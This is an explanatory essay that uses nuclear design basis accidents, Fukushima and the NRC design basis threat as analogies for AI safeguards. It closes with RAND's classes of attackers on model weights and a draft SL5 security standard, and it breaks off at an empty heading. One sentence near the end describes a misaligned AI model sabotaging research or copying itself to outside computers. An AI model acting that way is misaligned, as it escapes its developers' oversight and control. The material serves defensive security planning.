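# Nuclear design basis and beyond-design-basis accidents as analogies for AI safeguards

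## How a reactor's design basis is set

A nuclear reactor's design basis is the set of conditions and events that its owner must show the plant can withstand in order to get a licence. It includes broken pipes, power cuts, earthquakes and floods, each up to a stated severity. Anything more severe or less likely is a beyond-design-basis event, which regulators handle by other means or, past some point of rarity, do not address. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) make a similar choice when they decide which attackers and failures their safeguards (measures against misuse, theft or harmful behaviour of a model) must stop. Reactor regulators have been working since the 1950s on how severe an event the protection must withstand. The similarity is structural, as few writers on AI use the term "design basis".

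A design basis accident is a postulated accident that the reactor's safety systems must keep within set limits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the plural "design bases" more narrowly in its rules, to mean the functions that a piece of equipment must perform and the values its designer works to. In *NRC's Regulatory Treatment of Design Basis and Beyond Design Basis Events*, a talk to industry lawyers, Frantz (2013) said that even equipment for severe accidents, which badly damage the core, has design bases in this sense.

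### From distance to safety systems

The United States first relied on distance to protect people from reactor accidents. In 1950 a safety committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the country's nuclear affairs, proposed an exclusion zone with a radius of R = 0.01√P, where R is in miles and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A reactor of 3,000 megawatts (thermal), about the size of many now running, would have needed 0.01 × √3,000,000, or about 17 miles of empty land on every side. This was practical for test reactors in the Idaho desert but not for a utility with customers in a city.

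A reactor could be built closer to a town if a sealed containment building would hold whatever escaped from it. The applicant then had to specify what the building must hold, and by the late 1950s reviewers and applicants had settled on the "maximum credible accident", the worst one for which they could find a believable cause. For a water-cooled reactor this was usually a break in the largest coolant pipe. The design requirements therefore depended on which accidents were considered credible. Reviewers treated a rupture of the reactor vessel itself as incredible, so plants did not have to be designed to withstand one.

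This arrangement changed as reactors got larger. In the 1960s the Commission's advisers came to doubt that a containment building would hold the molten core of one of the big plants then on order, and the emphasis moved to keeping the core from melting, with emergency pumps, water tanks and diesel generators. A single maximum accident cannot set the requirements for all that equipment, because different events place the greatest demands on the pumps and the control rods. Designers therefore work from a list of design basis accidents.

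The older thinking persists. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposal of July 2026, would still have applicants assume a release of radioactive material as large as a substantial core meltdown would cause, and show that a person at the edge of the exclusion area would receive no more than 25 rem in any two hours. The old phrase is also back in use. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, a law firm's summary, builders of very small reactors could choose between a "maximum hypothetical accident", a deliberately pessimistic bound, and a "maximum credible accident", which leaves out physically unrealistic assumptions.

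### The procedure, and a large pipe break

The analysis of design basis accidents runs in a fixed order.

1. The designer lists initiating events, the first faults in a chain: a pump trips, a valve sticks, a pipe breaks. For large water-cooled reactors Chapter 15 of the NRC's Standard Review Plan supplies the traditional list. For other designs the NRC's *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* offers guidance on building one from scratch.
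2. The designer groups events that affect the plant in similar ways and picks the worst of each group, the bounding event. A plant that copes with it should cope with the rest.
3. The analyst assumes that one more component fails, and chooses the one whose loss hurts most. This is the single-failure assumption.
4. The analyst calculates what follows on pessimistic assumptions, and as a rule counts only on "safety-related" equipment, which manufacturers must build and test to the strictest standards.
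5. The analyst compares the result with acceptance limits that the regulator fixed beforehand.

If one of the main coolant pipes in a pressurised water reactor, the most common kind, broke in two, water would pour from both ends. Engineers call this a double-ended guillotine break. The pipe is about 30 inches across, and the reactor's water is at about 150 times atmospheric pressure and around 300°C. Within half a minute, most of the water would flash to steam and escape. The chain reaction would stop because it depends on water to slow its neutrons, but radioactive decay would keep heating the fuel. This decay would initially produce 6 or 7 percent of full power, or roughly 200 megawatts in a 3,000-megawatt core.

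As the pressure falls, tanks of water under compressed gas empty into the vessel. Pumps powered by diesel generators then take over, because the analyst also assumes that the outside grid is down. The single failure in this case is that one diesel does not start, which disables half the pumps. The analyst calculates the temperature of the cladding, the thin zirconium-alloy tube around each column of fuel pellets, until rising water quenches it. Under the older of two permitted methods, the analyst assumes that the reactor starts at 102 percent of its licensed power and that decay heat is 20 percent above a 1971 standard. The newer method allows a realistic model, provided the analyst quantifies the uncertainty and shows a high probability of staying within the limits.

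Those limits are in section 50.46 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the NRC would republish them with the same figures. The cladding may not exceed 2,200°F (1,204°C), and oxidation may not consume more than 17 percent of its thickness at any point. Both limits come from the chemistry of zirconium, which reacts with hot steam, gives off heat, and becomes brittle enough to shatter when cold water reaches it. The reaction also makes hydrogen, which may not exceed 1 percent of the amount that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and the cooling must continue for as long as the fuel needs it.

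Suppose the calculated temperature is 2,050°F, which passes by 150 degrees. If an engineer later finds an error in the computer model and correcting it raises the result by 60 degrees, the plant still passes, but its owner must report the error within 30 days because the rule counts any change of more than 50°F as significant. The choice of measure is open to argument. A petitioner, citing German practice, asked the NRC to replace the temperature and oxidation limits with a cap on the share of fuel rods that rupture, set at 1 percent for small breaks and 10 percent for large ones. The NRC (2025) denied the petition.

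### Where the design basis sits in defence in depth

Design basis accidents are one layer of a larger scheme, defence in depth: successive, independent layers of protection, each meant to work if the one before it fails. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, set out five levels in 1996. For the pipe break they look like this:

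| Level | Aim | Examples for the pipe break | Design basis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults | Tough steel, good welds, regular inspection | Within |
| 2 | Catch faults early | Leak detectors, automatic controls, early shutdown | Within |
| 3 | Keep a design basis accident within its limits | Emergency cooling, diesel generators, containment | Within |
| 4 | Limit the damage when level 3 fails | Extra pumps, hydrogen control, venting | Beyond |
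| 5 | Protect people from a release | Sheltering, evacuation | Beyond |

The five-step analysis belongs to level 3. Levels 4 and 5 exist because the list of accidents might be wrong or the safety systems might not work. The NRC's old glossary entry *Beyond design-basis accidents* describes the accidents past level 3 as ones that could happen but that designers did not fully consider, because they thought them "too unlikely".

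### What the method buys and what it leaves out

A design basis is valuable because it gives engineers a task they can finish. "Make the reactor safe" is open-ended, whereas "keep the cladding under 2,200°F after this break, with that diesel out" calls for a calculation that a second team can repeat, so any disagreement is about a specific number. The list of events also determines which equipment must meet the more expensive requirements, and so where the money is spent.

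The price is everything outside the list, starting with multiple failures. The single-failure assumption gives designers a reason to install two trains of pumps where one would do, and two trains are much better than one as long as they fail independently. If each fails to start once in 100 demands, both fail together once in 10,000. But trains share designs, maintenance crews, fuel suppliers and basements. Say that 5 percent of failures have a cause that takes out both. The chance of losing both is then 0.01 × 0.05, or 5 in 10,000, plus about 1 in 10,000 for coincidence. The plant is six times worse off than the simple sum suggested, and the single-failure analysis looks exactly the same. (The figures are illustrative.)

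Operator error is another gap in the design basis. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and caused a small leak. The emergency pumps started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and throttled the pumps. Decades of attention to a break in the largest pipe had done little to prepare anyone for this.

Regulators closed some of these gaps one at a time. The NRC has separate rules for station blackout, in which a plant loses all alternating-current power, including power from its diesel generators, and for events in which the control rods fail to shut the reactor down. Both involve more than a single failure, and experience prompted both rules.

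Legal Planet's *Going Beyond the "Design-Basis Event"* (2012) called the approach "a crude tool". It objected that people who build behind a levee designed for the 100-year storm believe they are safe for a century. The standard actually means a 1 percent chance of flooding every year, which is 26 percent over 30 years and 63 percent over a century. The version published by the Center for Progressive Reform, *Going Beyond the Design Basis Event*, also objected that the method does not encourage planning for the unexpected. The essay drew on an NRC task force that had reviewed the rules after the 2011 Fukushima accident. This second objection is fair to the method on its own, but it has less force against a plant with working fourth and fifth levels.

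### Frequency bands for advanced reactors

Calling an accident "credible" was always a judgment about its likelihood. Probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often chains of failures occur and what harm they do, lets analysts quantify that likelihood. An industry project led by the utility Southern Company applied this method to reactors that do not use ordinary water as coolant. Southern Company's *Risk-Informed Performance-Based Guidance for Non-Light Water Reactor Licensing Basis Development* (2018) was a working draft. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, published the finished guidance as NEI 18-04, and the NRC endorsed it in 2020.

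NEI 18-04 sorts event sequences by frequency, where a sequence includes the initiating event and everything that then works or fails. Sequences expected more than once in 100 plant-years are anticipated operational occurrences. Design basis events range from 1 in 100 down to 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, and beyond-design-basis events from 1 in 10,000 down to 5 in 10 million. Design basis accidents are a separate category, which the analyst derives by rerunning the design basis events with only safety-related equipment working.

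Suppose an initiating event strikes the two-train plant once in 1,000 years. With the common cause counted, the event plus the loss of both trains has a frequency of 0.001 × 0.0006, or 6 in 10 million per year, just inside the beyond-design-basis band. An analyst who overlooked the common cause would get 1 in 10 million and drop the sequence. The bands therefore bring multiple failures into the analysis, but only those that somebody has modelled. With a cut-off this low, the least certain estimate in the model can determine whether a sequence is included.

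### The 2026 proposal

On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed to write frequency into its ordinary reactor rules as well. An executive order of May 2025 had told the agency to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" and to concentrate on credible, realistic risks. The NRC also wanted to fix its general definitions, which make "safety-related" equipment depend on "design basis events" without defining those events. The traditional list of events fits large water-cooled reactors better than newer designs. When the NRC (2026) announced the proposal as part of a much broader package, Chairman Ho Nieh said the package "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The NRC expects the whole package to save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting.

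Under the proposal, a design basis event is an initiating event at or above a frequency threshold that the NRC accepts. A beyond-design-basis event falls between that threshold and a lower one for credibility, or is named in a regulation. The threshold values are in a draft guide. *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's standing panel of expert advisers, gives them as 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per reactor-year, at the upper 95 percent confidence bound. Events above the first threshold get the traditional pessimistic analysis. For events between the two, analysts may use realistic assumptions and count on ordinary equipment that the event leaves intact, but they must look for "cliff edges", where a slightly worse event would do far more harm. Events below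 the second threshold need no analysis unless another regulation requires it.

The draft guide sorts initiating events, while NEI 18-04 sorts sequences, which makes a large difference in the two-train plant. Under the draft guide, the once-in-1,000-years event is a design basis event, and its analysis assumes that one train is lost. Losing both trains falls into neither category unless another rule covers it. The NRC chose initiating events because estimating sequence frequencies would typically require a full risk assessment, which this part of its rules does not demand. It also acknowledged that the new definitions could remove from consideration some events that no regulation names.

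The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called the approach viable but had several concerns. Because risk depends on consequences as well as frequency, the committee suggested limits on consequences within each category. It was also concerned that "design basis event" would have a different meaning under this approach than under NEI 18-04, and that "design basis accident" would remain undefined. The draft guide treats compliance with the existing rules as proof of adequate defence in depth. The committee accepted this for the large water-cooled reactors on which those rules were based, but doubted it for novel designs with little operating history. It also warned that the breadth and speed of the rewrite could leave contradictions.

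The proposal would also let owners reclassify the guillotine break. An optional section, 50.46a, sets a "transition break size", which for most existing pressurised water reactors is the largest pipe connected to the main coolant loops. Any larger break becomes a beyond-design-basis accident. Emergency cooling must still cope with it, but the analyst may assume that grid power is available and that no additional component fails. The NRC suggested the same idea in 2005, and its separate *Draft Interim Staff Guidance* would allow similar treatment for certain break locations.

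The case for the change is that such breaks do not seem to happen. Idaho National Laboratory (2026) found no documented guillotine break from the mechanisms it studied, but noted uncertainty about ageing, earthquakes and combined forms of degradation. With no events in N reactor-years, however, the upper 95 percent bound on the yearly rate is about 3/N. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the bound is about 1.5 in 10,000, which would keep the break inside the design basis under the draft guide's own cut-off. Reclassifying the break therefore also requires fracture mechanics and expert judgment.

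The proposed definitions would bind applications submitted from 180 days after the final rule takes effect, and existing plants could opt in. The comment period closed on 31 August 2026, and the NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026), slides from a public meeting that month, gave December 2026 as the estimated date for the final rule. Nieh was less definite in July, when Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* quoted him as expecting the commissioners to review the final rule "around the end of this year or perhaps early next year".

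## What happens when the design basis is exceeded

Until the late 1970s, US regulators made few plans for reactor accidents more severe than those on the design basis list. They expected a plant that could survive a break in its largest pipe to survive less severe accidents as well. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study gave them reason to doubt this, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island supported its findings. The NRC then added rules and procedures for some of the accidents that the list had missed. The 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi was different because the plant's owner had planned for a tsunami, but for one less than half as high as the one that came.

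### What WASH-1400 found

The Atomic Energy Commission started the Reactor Safety Study in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen of MIT. Engineers usually call it by its report number, WASH-1400. Earlier attempts to estimate the chance of a severe accident had gone badly. According to *WASH-1400*, an NRC history of the study (Bartel, 2016), a contractor in the 1960s estimated the chance of a catastrophe at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million billion per year. The Commission did not believe the estimate and attributed the error to the difficulty of estimating common-cause failures.

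Rasmussen's team used fault trees, in which the analyst starts from an unwanted event, such as "no water reaches the core", and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An engineer can then compare how much each combination adds to the event's probability and spend money on fixing the largest contributor, which may be a single valve that two pumps share.

In the final report, published in October 1975, the team found that small leaks mattered much more than people had thought and large pipe breaks mattered less. A large break releases the pressure along with the water, so high-volume pumps can refill the vessel automatically. A small leak drains the water while the pressure stays high, so only high-pressure pumps, which deliver less, can force water in. The accident is slower and depends more on the operators. The team also identified station blackout as an important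 route to core damage. It estimated that severe accidents were more likely than experts had supposed, but that most would do less harm.

Critics in Congress thought the report sounded too certain, and the NRC appointed a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis. In 1978 the panel endorsed the method but found that the report understated its uncertainties and did not deal properly with human error, fires and earthquakes. It also faulted the NRC for paying too little attention to small leaks and operators' mistakes. In January 1979 the agency accepted these findings and withdrew its endorsement of the report's executive summary (*Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issues Policy Statement on Reactor Safety Study*, 1979).

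### Three Mile Island and the new procedures

The accident at Three Mile Island, a small leak made worse by human error, came two months later, on 28 March 1979. Rasmussen's team had not predicted the exact sequence. According to Bartel, the team had studied a different make of pressurised water reactor, and its fault trees had no branch in which operators cut off the water because they misread a meter. But the team had identified small leaks as a route to core damage and had expected the containment to hold after one, as it largely did, which is probably as much as a regulator can ask of any list of scenarios.

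The operators' mistake was understandable. The stuck relief valve sat on top of the pressuriser, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure, and a panel light indicated that the valve had closed. As steam escaped through the valve, the water level in the tank rose even though the reactor was losing water. The operators had been trained above all not to let the tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency pumps.

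Emergency procedures at the time were event-based. Each covered one accident, so operators had to identify the accident before they could choose a procedure. In the early 1980s, under NRC pressure, the industry rewrote them as symptom-based procedures. Operators now monitor a few vital functions (stopping the chain reaction, keeping the core covered and cooled, and keeping the containment intact) and respond to whichever is failing, without first having to identify the cause.

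One useful symptom is how far the water is below its boiling point. At 150 atmospheres water boils at about 342°C, so water at 300°C is 42 degrees below boiling. If the pressure falls to 70 atmospheres, the boiling point drops to about 285°C and the same water starts turning to steam. An operator who sees the water nearing its boiling point keeps the pumps running, whatever the tank level seems to show. The procedures no longer depend on a correct diagnosis, though they still depend on working instruments.

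### The blackout rule and the 1985 policy

The NRC issued a rule for station blackout in 1988, thirteen years after the study had identified the risk. The rule requires each plant to cope without alternating current for a set time, which depends on how reliable its diesel generators are and how often the local grid fails. For most plants this came to four or eight hours. That was sensible for a storm that takes down power lines, and it assumed that somebody would restore power the same day.

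The NRC at first planned a rule covering severe accidents in general. The industry began its own research programme in 1981, partly to head off such a rule, and by 1984 had concluded that severe accidents were extremely unlikely and would release much less radioactivity than earlier studies had calculated. In its 1985 severe accident policy, the NRC declared that existing plants posed no undue risk and dropped the planned rule. It expected more of new designs, including a probabilistic risk assessment. Owners of existing plants had to search each one for weak points, and in the 1990s they voluntarily adopted guidelines for managing a melting core. Under the policy, owners found cheap improvements that a general rule might have missed, but much of the preparation for a core melt was left outside the regulations.

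### Fukushima Daiichi

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built Fukushima Daiichi to withstand a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height that an earthquake in Chile had produced on that coast in 1960. According to *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012), TEPCO put the seawater intakes 4 metres above sea level and the main buildings at 10 metres. In 2002, after Japan's civil engineering society published a new method for estimating tsunami heights, the company voluntarily raised its design tsunami to 5.7 metres. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, neither reviewed the new figure nor put it in the licensing documents. The last estimate before the accident was 6.1 metres.

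In 2008 TEPCO simulated a tsunami that reached about 15.7 metres at one end of the site. Acton and Hibbs thought the simulation modelled a repeat of a great earthquake in the year 869. The Japanese government's investigators later established that TEPCO got the 15.7 metres by moving the source of an 1896 earthquake south, to the sea floor off Fukushima. They found that the model of the 869 earthquake gave about 9 metres. TEPCO doubted the results and said it would pursue them with the civil engineering society. It reported them to the regulator on 7 March 2011.

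The earthquake struck four days later, at magnitude 9.0. It destroyed all six power lines to the plant. The three running reactors shut down, and the diesel generators started as designed. The tsunami arrived about 45 minutes later. TEPCO and the engineering society later estimated that it was 13.1 metres high just before landfall, and it reached 14 or 15 metres in height over much of the site. It wrecked the seawater pumps that cooled most of the diesels, and 11 of the 12 diesels in service failed. It also flooded the batteries of units 1 and 2 and the switchgear needed to connect outside power.

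The operators of those two units lost their instruments, so they could no longer use a symptom-based response. They collected batteries from their own cars to get a few gauges working. Fuel damage at unit 1 began within three or four hours of the earthquake. Unit 3's batteries lasted about thirty hours, despite a design life of eight, but all three cores eventually melted. Hydrogen explosions wrecked the reactor buildings of units 1, 3 and 4.

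### Preventable or unforeseeable

In its June 2012 inquiry report, TEPCO maintained that nobody could have anticipated such a tsunami. In July, a Japanese parliamentary commission called the accident man-made, and in October a TEPCO reform task force conceded that the company could have acted sooner. Acton and Hibbs had already concluded that the accident was preventable. Two tsunami specialists, Synolakis and Kânoğlu, reached the same conclusion in *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (2015), which compared four plants on the same 230 kilometres of coast whose owners had prepared for very different waves. The wave heights are approximate and use local reference levels.

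| Plant | Tsunami expected before 2011 (m) | Tsunami in 2011 (m) | Ground level (m) | Diesels damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onagawa | 13.6 | 13 | 14.8 | 2 of 8 |
| Fukushima Daiichi | 6.1 | 13 | 10–13 | 12 of 13 |
| Fukushima Daini | 5.0 | 9 | 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Tokai Daini | 5.7 | 5 | 8 | 1 of 3 |

The tsunami was about as high at Onagawa as at Fukushima Daiichi, but it left Onagawa almost undamaged. At Tokai Daini, the owner was partway through walling off and sealing the pits that held the seawater pumps. Water got into the pit where the sealing was unfinished, and the plant lost one of its three diesel generators. The sealed pit stayed dry, and the other two generators kept running.

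TEPCO's defence has some merit regarding the earthquake. Government seismologists had estimated a 99 percent chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake in the region within thirty years, and hardly anyone expected a 9.0. Acton and Hibbs claim only that better practice "might" have predicted the disaster. In March 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former TEPCO executives because prosecutors had not proved that the executives could have foreseen a tsunami higher than the plant's 10-metre ground level.

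A criminal court needs proof of what particular people could have known. A design basis needs much less, only a reasonable estimate that an event is frequent enough to matter. Japanese researchers had found layers of sediment which suggested that massive tsunamis had flooded the region about once in 1,000 years. The chance of at least one during a plant's 40-year life is

1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 0.039,

or about 4 percent. Ten such sites, if their risks were independent, would have a 33 percent chance of at least one between them. A yearly frequency of 1 in 1,000 is also well inside the design basis band of NEI 18-04, which runs down to 1 in 10,000. The researchers could have been wrong by nearly a factor of ten without moving the event out of the band.

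The finding that the accident was preventable is sound. The model of the 869 earthquake produced a wave of only about 9 metres at Daiichi, so it does not show that a 13-metre wave there was a thousand-year event. But 9 metres would have been enough to swamp the seawater pumps, which stood near the 4-metre level. A wave of that height damaged nine of the twelve diesels at Fukushima Daini, which kept one outside power line and avoided a meltdown. TEPCO also did not need an exact forecast, because watertight rooms and a generator on higher ground would have helped against a wide range of waves. European owners had strengthened their plants against flooding after a storm surge got into the Blayais plant in France in 1999.

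### The American response: portable equipment

The NRC's task force on Fukushima recommended that plants be able to cope with a blackout for eight hours, then for 72 hours with extra equipment, and after that with outside help. In March 2012 the agency ordered owners to prepare for a blackout of indefinite length. In 2019 it turned the order into a rule, section 50.155 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*. The owner must assume that an extreme natural event has cut off all alternating current and normal access to the "ultimate heat sink", the sea, river or lake that carries away the plant's heat. The staff must then be able to maintain or restore core cooling, spent fuel pool cooling and containment at every reactor on the site at once.

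The rule does not specify which flood or earthquake caused the damage. It applies to hardware the same approach as symptom-based procedures, which let operators respond without first identifying the cause. The industry's version, FLEX, has three stages. Staff first use batteries and steam-driven pumps already in the plant, then bring out portable generators, pumps and hoses kept on site, and finally call for heavier equipment from national depots.

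Some commenters on the draft rule wanted plant owners to assume that the batteries had failed too, as they had at units 1 and 2. The NRC's notice of the final rule, *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), allows the main analysis to count on batteries but also requires owners to have a fallback in which workers run a steam-driven pump by hand and read the sensors with portable meters.

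The commissioners disagreed about how severe a flood or earthquake the portable equipment had to be protected against. After Fukushima, the NRC had made every owner recalculate the site's flood and earthquake hazards with current methods. About two-thirds of US plants faced flood hazards beyond those in their original design, according to *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation*, a critical statement from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. The staff's draft would have made owners protect the portable equipment against the recalculated hazards. In January 2019 the commissioners voted 3–2, along party lines, to remove that requirement, as Exchange Monitor reported in *Divided NRC Approves Post Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule*. The final rule requires "reasonable" protection only against natural events as large as those assumed in the plant's design basis.

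The majority relied on the Backfit Rule, which limits what the NRC can require of a plant that is already licensed. A new requirement must be necessary for adequate protection of the public or bring a substantial gain in safety that justifies its cost. The majority reasoned that the original flood calculations already contained cautious assumptions, so adequate protection did not require more, and that the NRC could order changes at individual plants where the new figures warranted them. The majority also dropped proposed requirements for drills, staffing and communications, leaving them to guidance. The expected cost per site fell from about $1.7 million to $110,000, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events*. Owners had by then spent more than $4 billion on extra equipment.

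Commissioner Jeff Baran called the decision "a complete U-turn" in a letter to a senator, which the NRC (2019) published. He wrote that the Commission had repeatedly and unanimously found protection against the updated hazards necessary, and that nobody who commented on the draft had questioned the need for it. The NRC's notice largely supports his account of the comments. It records requests to move the requirement to another paragraph, where owners would have more freedom in how to meet it.

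The dissenters also had the stronger engineering argument. Suppose, for illustration, that a flood above the design level comes once in 1,000 years, and that portable pumps stored out of its reach work nine times in ten. Such floods then cause core damage about once in 10,000 years. If the flood also disables the pumps, core damage comes once in 1,000 years, as it would without them. Many owners store their equipment well above the required level, and the NRC kept its power to order improvements at individual plants. But the rule as written lets a single flood disable both the plant and its backup, as happened to the diesels at Daiichi.

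### The international response: designing for more

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gave designers more of the responsibility. Its design requirements, SSR-2/1, published in 2012 and revised in 2016 with the lessons of Fukushima, add a category called design extension conditions. These are accidents that are more severe than design basis accidents, or that involve additional failures, and that the design must still take into account. A 2024 IAEA safety guide describes two kinds, those in which the fuel stays largely intact, as it should in a blackout that the plant copes with, and those in which the core melts and the containment has to withstand it.

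The rules for analysing accidents beyond the design basis are looser than those for design basis accidents. Designers may use realistic assumptions instead of pessimistic ones, and may put the equipment added for these accidents in a lower safety class. Emergency services must still be able to handle the result. Any sheltering or evacuation must be limited in area and duration, and there must be enough time to carry it out.

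Some accidents would fail that test however well the emergency services performed. The IAEA requires "practical elimination" of these accidents, which means the designer must show that an early or large release is physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, extremely unlikely. An early release is too fast for protective action to be fully effective, and a large release is one that limited action could not deal with. In a standard example, the core melts while the vessel is still at high pressure, then bursts out with enough force to break the containment. The usual remedy is a set of dedicated valves that lower the pressure first.

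Practical elimination resembles the old judgment that a rupture of the reactor vessel was incredible, except that the designer now has to demonstrate it. Experts and campaigners dispute how strong the demonstration must be. Joint Project's *Non Paper Espoo Guidance* (2023), from a network of European non-governmental groups, insists that a calculated probability below some cut-off is not enough. That is right, because a calculation leaves out whatever the analyst failed to think of. A physical argument, such as that a valve makes sustained high pressure impossible, is more convincing than a lower calculated probability, though the designer still has to show that the valve will open.

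The two responses overlap, since the IAEA also wants new plants to have connections for portable pumps and generators, but they differ in what planners must foresee. The American rule starts from lost functions and needs no list of causes, but it depends on the equipment surviving and on workers moving it around a damaged site, perhaps in the dark. The IAEA's approach builds the protection in before the plant opens, when doing so costs least. However, it needs another list of scenarios, based on engineering judgment and risk assessment, which may be incomplete, as the first list was. It also applies mainly to new plants, and each country decides how far to apply it to old ones. Neither agency compares these measures with AI safeguards, so any similarity is structural.

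Reactor designers have begun to use practical elimination in a way that worries some regulators. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2025), a plan for rewriting the design requirements, describes the findings of a forum of regulators reviewing small modular reactors. The forum found that many of these designs propose alternatives to the usual equipment for limiting a severe accident, including the claim that they have practically eliminated certain accidents. The claim may be justified for a small core that cools itself, but most of these designs have little operating history to check it against. The IAEA plans to publish the new requirements in 2031.

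## Choosing the attackers that AI safeguards must withstand

Design basis accidents cover failed equipment and natural events. For deliberate attacks, nuclear regulators use a design basis threat, which describes the attackers that a site's security must defeat by their numbers, skills, equipment and inside help. AI developers write a similar description when they set out a threat model. The comparison does not appear in the AI documents discussed here, so it rests only on the similar structure of the two descriptions.

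### The attacker in the nuclear rules

The NRC has had design basis threats in its rules since 1979 and expects plant owners to defend against them "with high assurance". The current rule, eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, covers sabotage that could release radioactivity and theft of nuclear material. The saboteurs are a well-trained, heavily armed group who know the plant and are willing to die. They may have an insider's help, and the threat also includes vehicle bombs and a cyber attack. The exact numbers that guard forces train against are in documents the public cannot read. The rule gives no frequency for these attacks, because an attacker chooses when and where to strike.

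The NRC has revised its description of the attackers that plants must prepare for as threats changed. It added the vehicle bomb in 1994, after the first bombing of the World Trade Center and after an intruder drove through the gate at Three Mile Island. In April 2003 it ordered plants to prepare for a stronger attacker, and *Design Basis Threat*, its 2007 final rule, added similar requirements to its general regulations.

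The NRC tests the defences with mock assaults, which federal law has required at each plant at least every three years since 2005. Attackers with laser-equipped weapons try to reach a "target set", a combination of equipment whose loss would probably damage the core, while the plant's guards try to stop them. The result depends on how hard the attackers try. In 2004 the industry gave the attackers' role to a company that also guarded about half of the country's plants, and critics complained of a conflict of interest.

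NRC's *§ 50.13 Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* excuses applicants from designing against attack by a foreign government or other enemy. The Atomic Energy Commission adopted this exemption in 1967, when an objector argued that a plant in Florida should be able to survive an attack from Cuba. The Commission answered that defending the country was the military's job and that no utility could design for the full range of modern weapons. A federal court agreed in 1968.

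The NRC used similar reasoning in 2007, when it left deliberate airliner crashes out of the design basis threat. A private guard force cannot shoot down an aircraft, so that task stayed with the government. Two years later, the agency classified such a crash as a beyond-design-basis event and required designers of new reactors to analyse it using realistic assumptions.

A limit based on what guards can manage can be abused. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* describes the strictness of the security rules as a significant issue in Congress, especially since September 2001. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NRC staff had removed some weapons from a draft description of the threat after the industry objected. The auditors thought this made it look as if the NRC had based the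 threat on what plants could afford to defend against rather than on what terrorists might bring.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

The policy research organisation RAND (2024) gives the most widely used description of attackers who target AI in its report on protecting model weights. The report sorts operations into five "operational capacity" classes, OC1 to OC5, and defines a security level for each class as the protection needed to stop operations in it.

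| Attacker class | Roughly comparable to | Budget up to | Level meant to stop it | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One capable person, several days | $1,000 | SL1 | Not set |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 | Not set |
| OC3: crime syndicates, insiders | Ten professionals, several months | $1 million | SL3 | 2 |
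| OC4: routine operations by leading state groups | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | SL4 | 4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, years | $1 billion | SL5 | 8 |

To assign defences to the levels, RAND listed 38 routes by which someone might steal weights, only some of them digital. Experts rated how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND then placed a defence against a route in the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1. Eight of the routes were infeasible for the first three classes but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals may never consider them.

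The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND itself thought SL5 was not possible in 2024.

The levels, as defined, also offer less protection than their labels suggest. A system at SL4 can still be breached by a state, just as a house behind a 100-year levee can still flood. SL4 should "likely thwart most" routine operations by institutions that can each run more than 100 of them a year. If it stopped 95 percent of these operations, and one institution made 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent.

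*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), released in March 2026, is a first draft of requirements for the highest level. It was written for a non-profit task force whose advisers include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. The requirements are meant to withstand RAND's OC5 attacker, and the main case is a laboratory close to automating its own AI research. The goal is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to, so the draft concentrates on buildings, chips and staff vetting, which take years to arrange.

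The proposed network has no outside connections. Inside it, the weights sit in separate enclaves with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. At an illustrative 100 kilobytes a second, a two-terabyte model would take about 230 days to leak out, which gives the owner time to notice. RAND's experts had argued heatedly about such limits, with some calling them very useful and others calling them ineffective and harmful to ordinary work.

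This would have a private company withstand the attackers that section 50.13 lets reactor owners ignore. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private staff vetting may not be good enough and that the government may have to help. They also count a misaligned AI model, which might sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers, as a kind of insider. Much of the protection against spies would also work against such a model, but the draft has no measures specifically for it.

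### Who is left out

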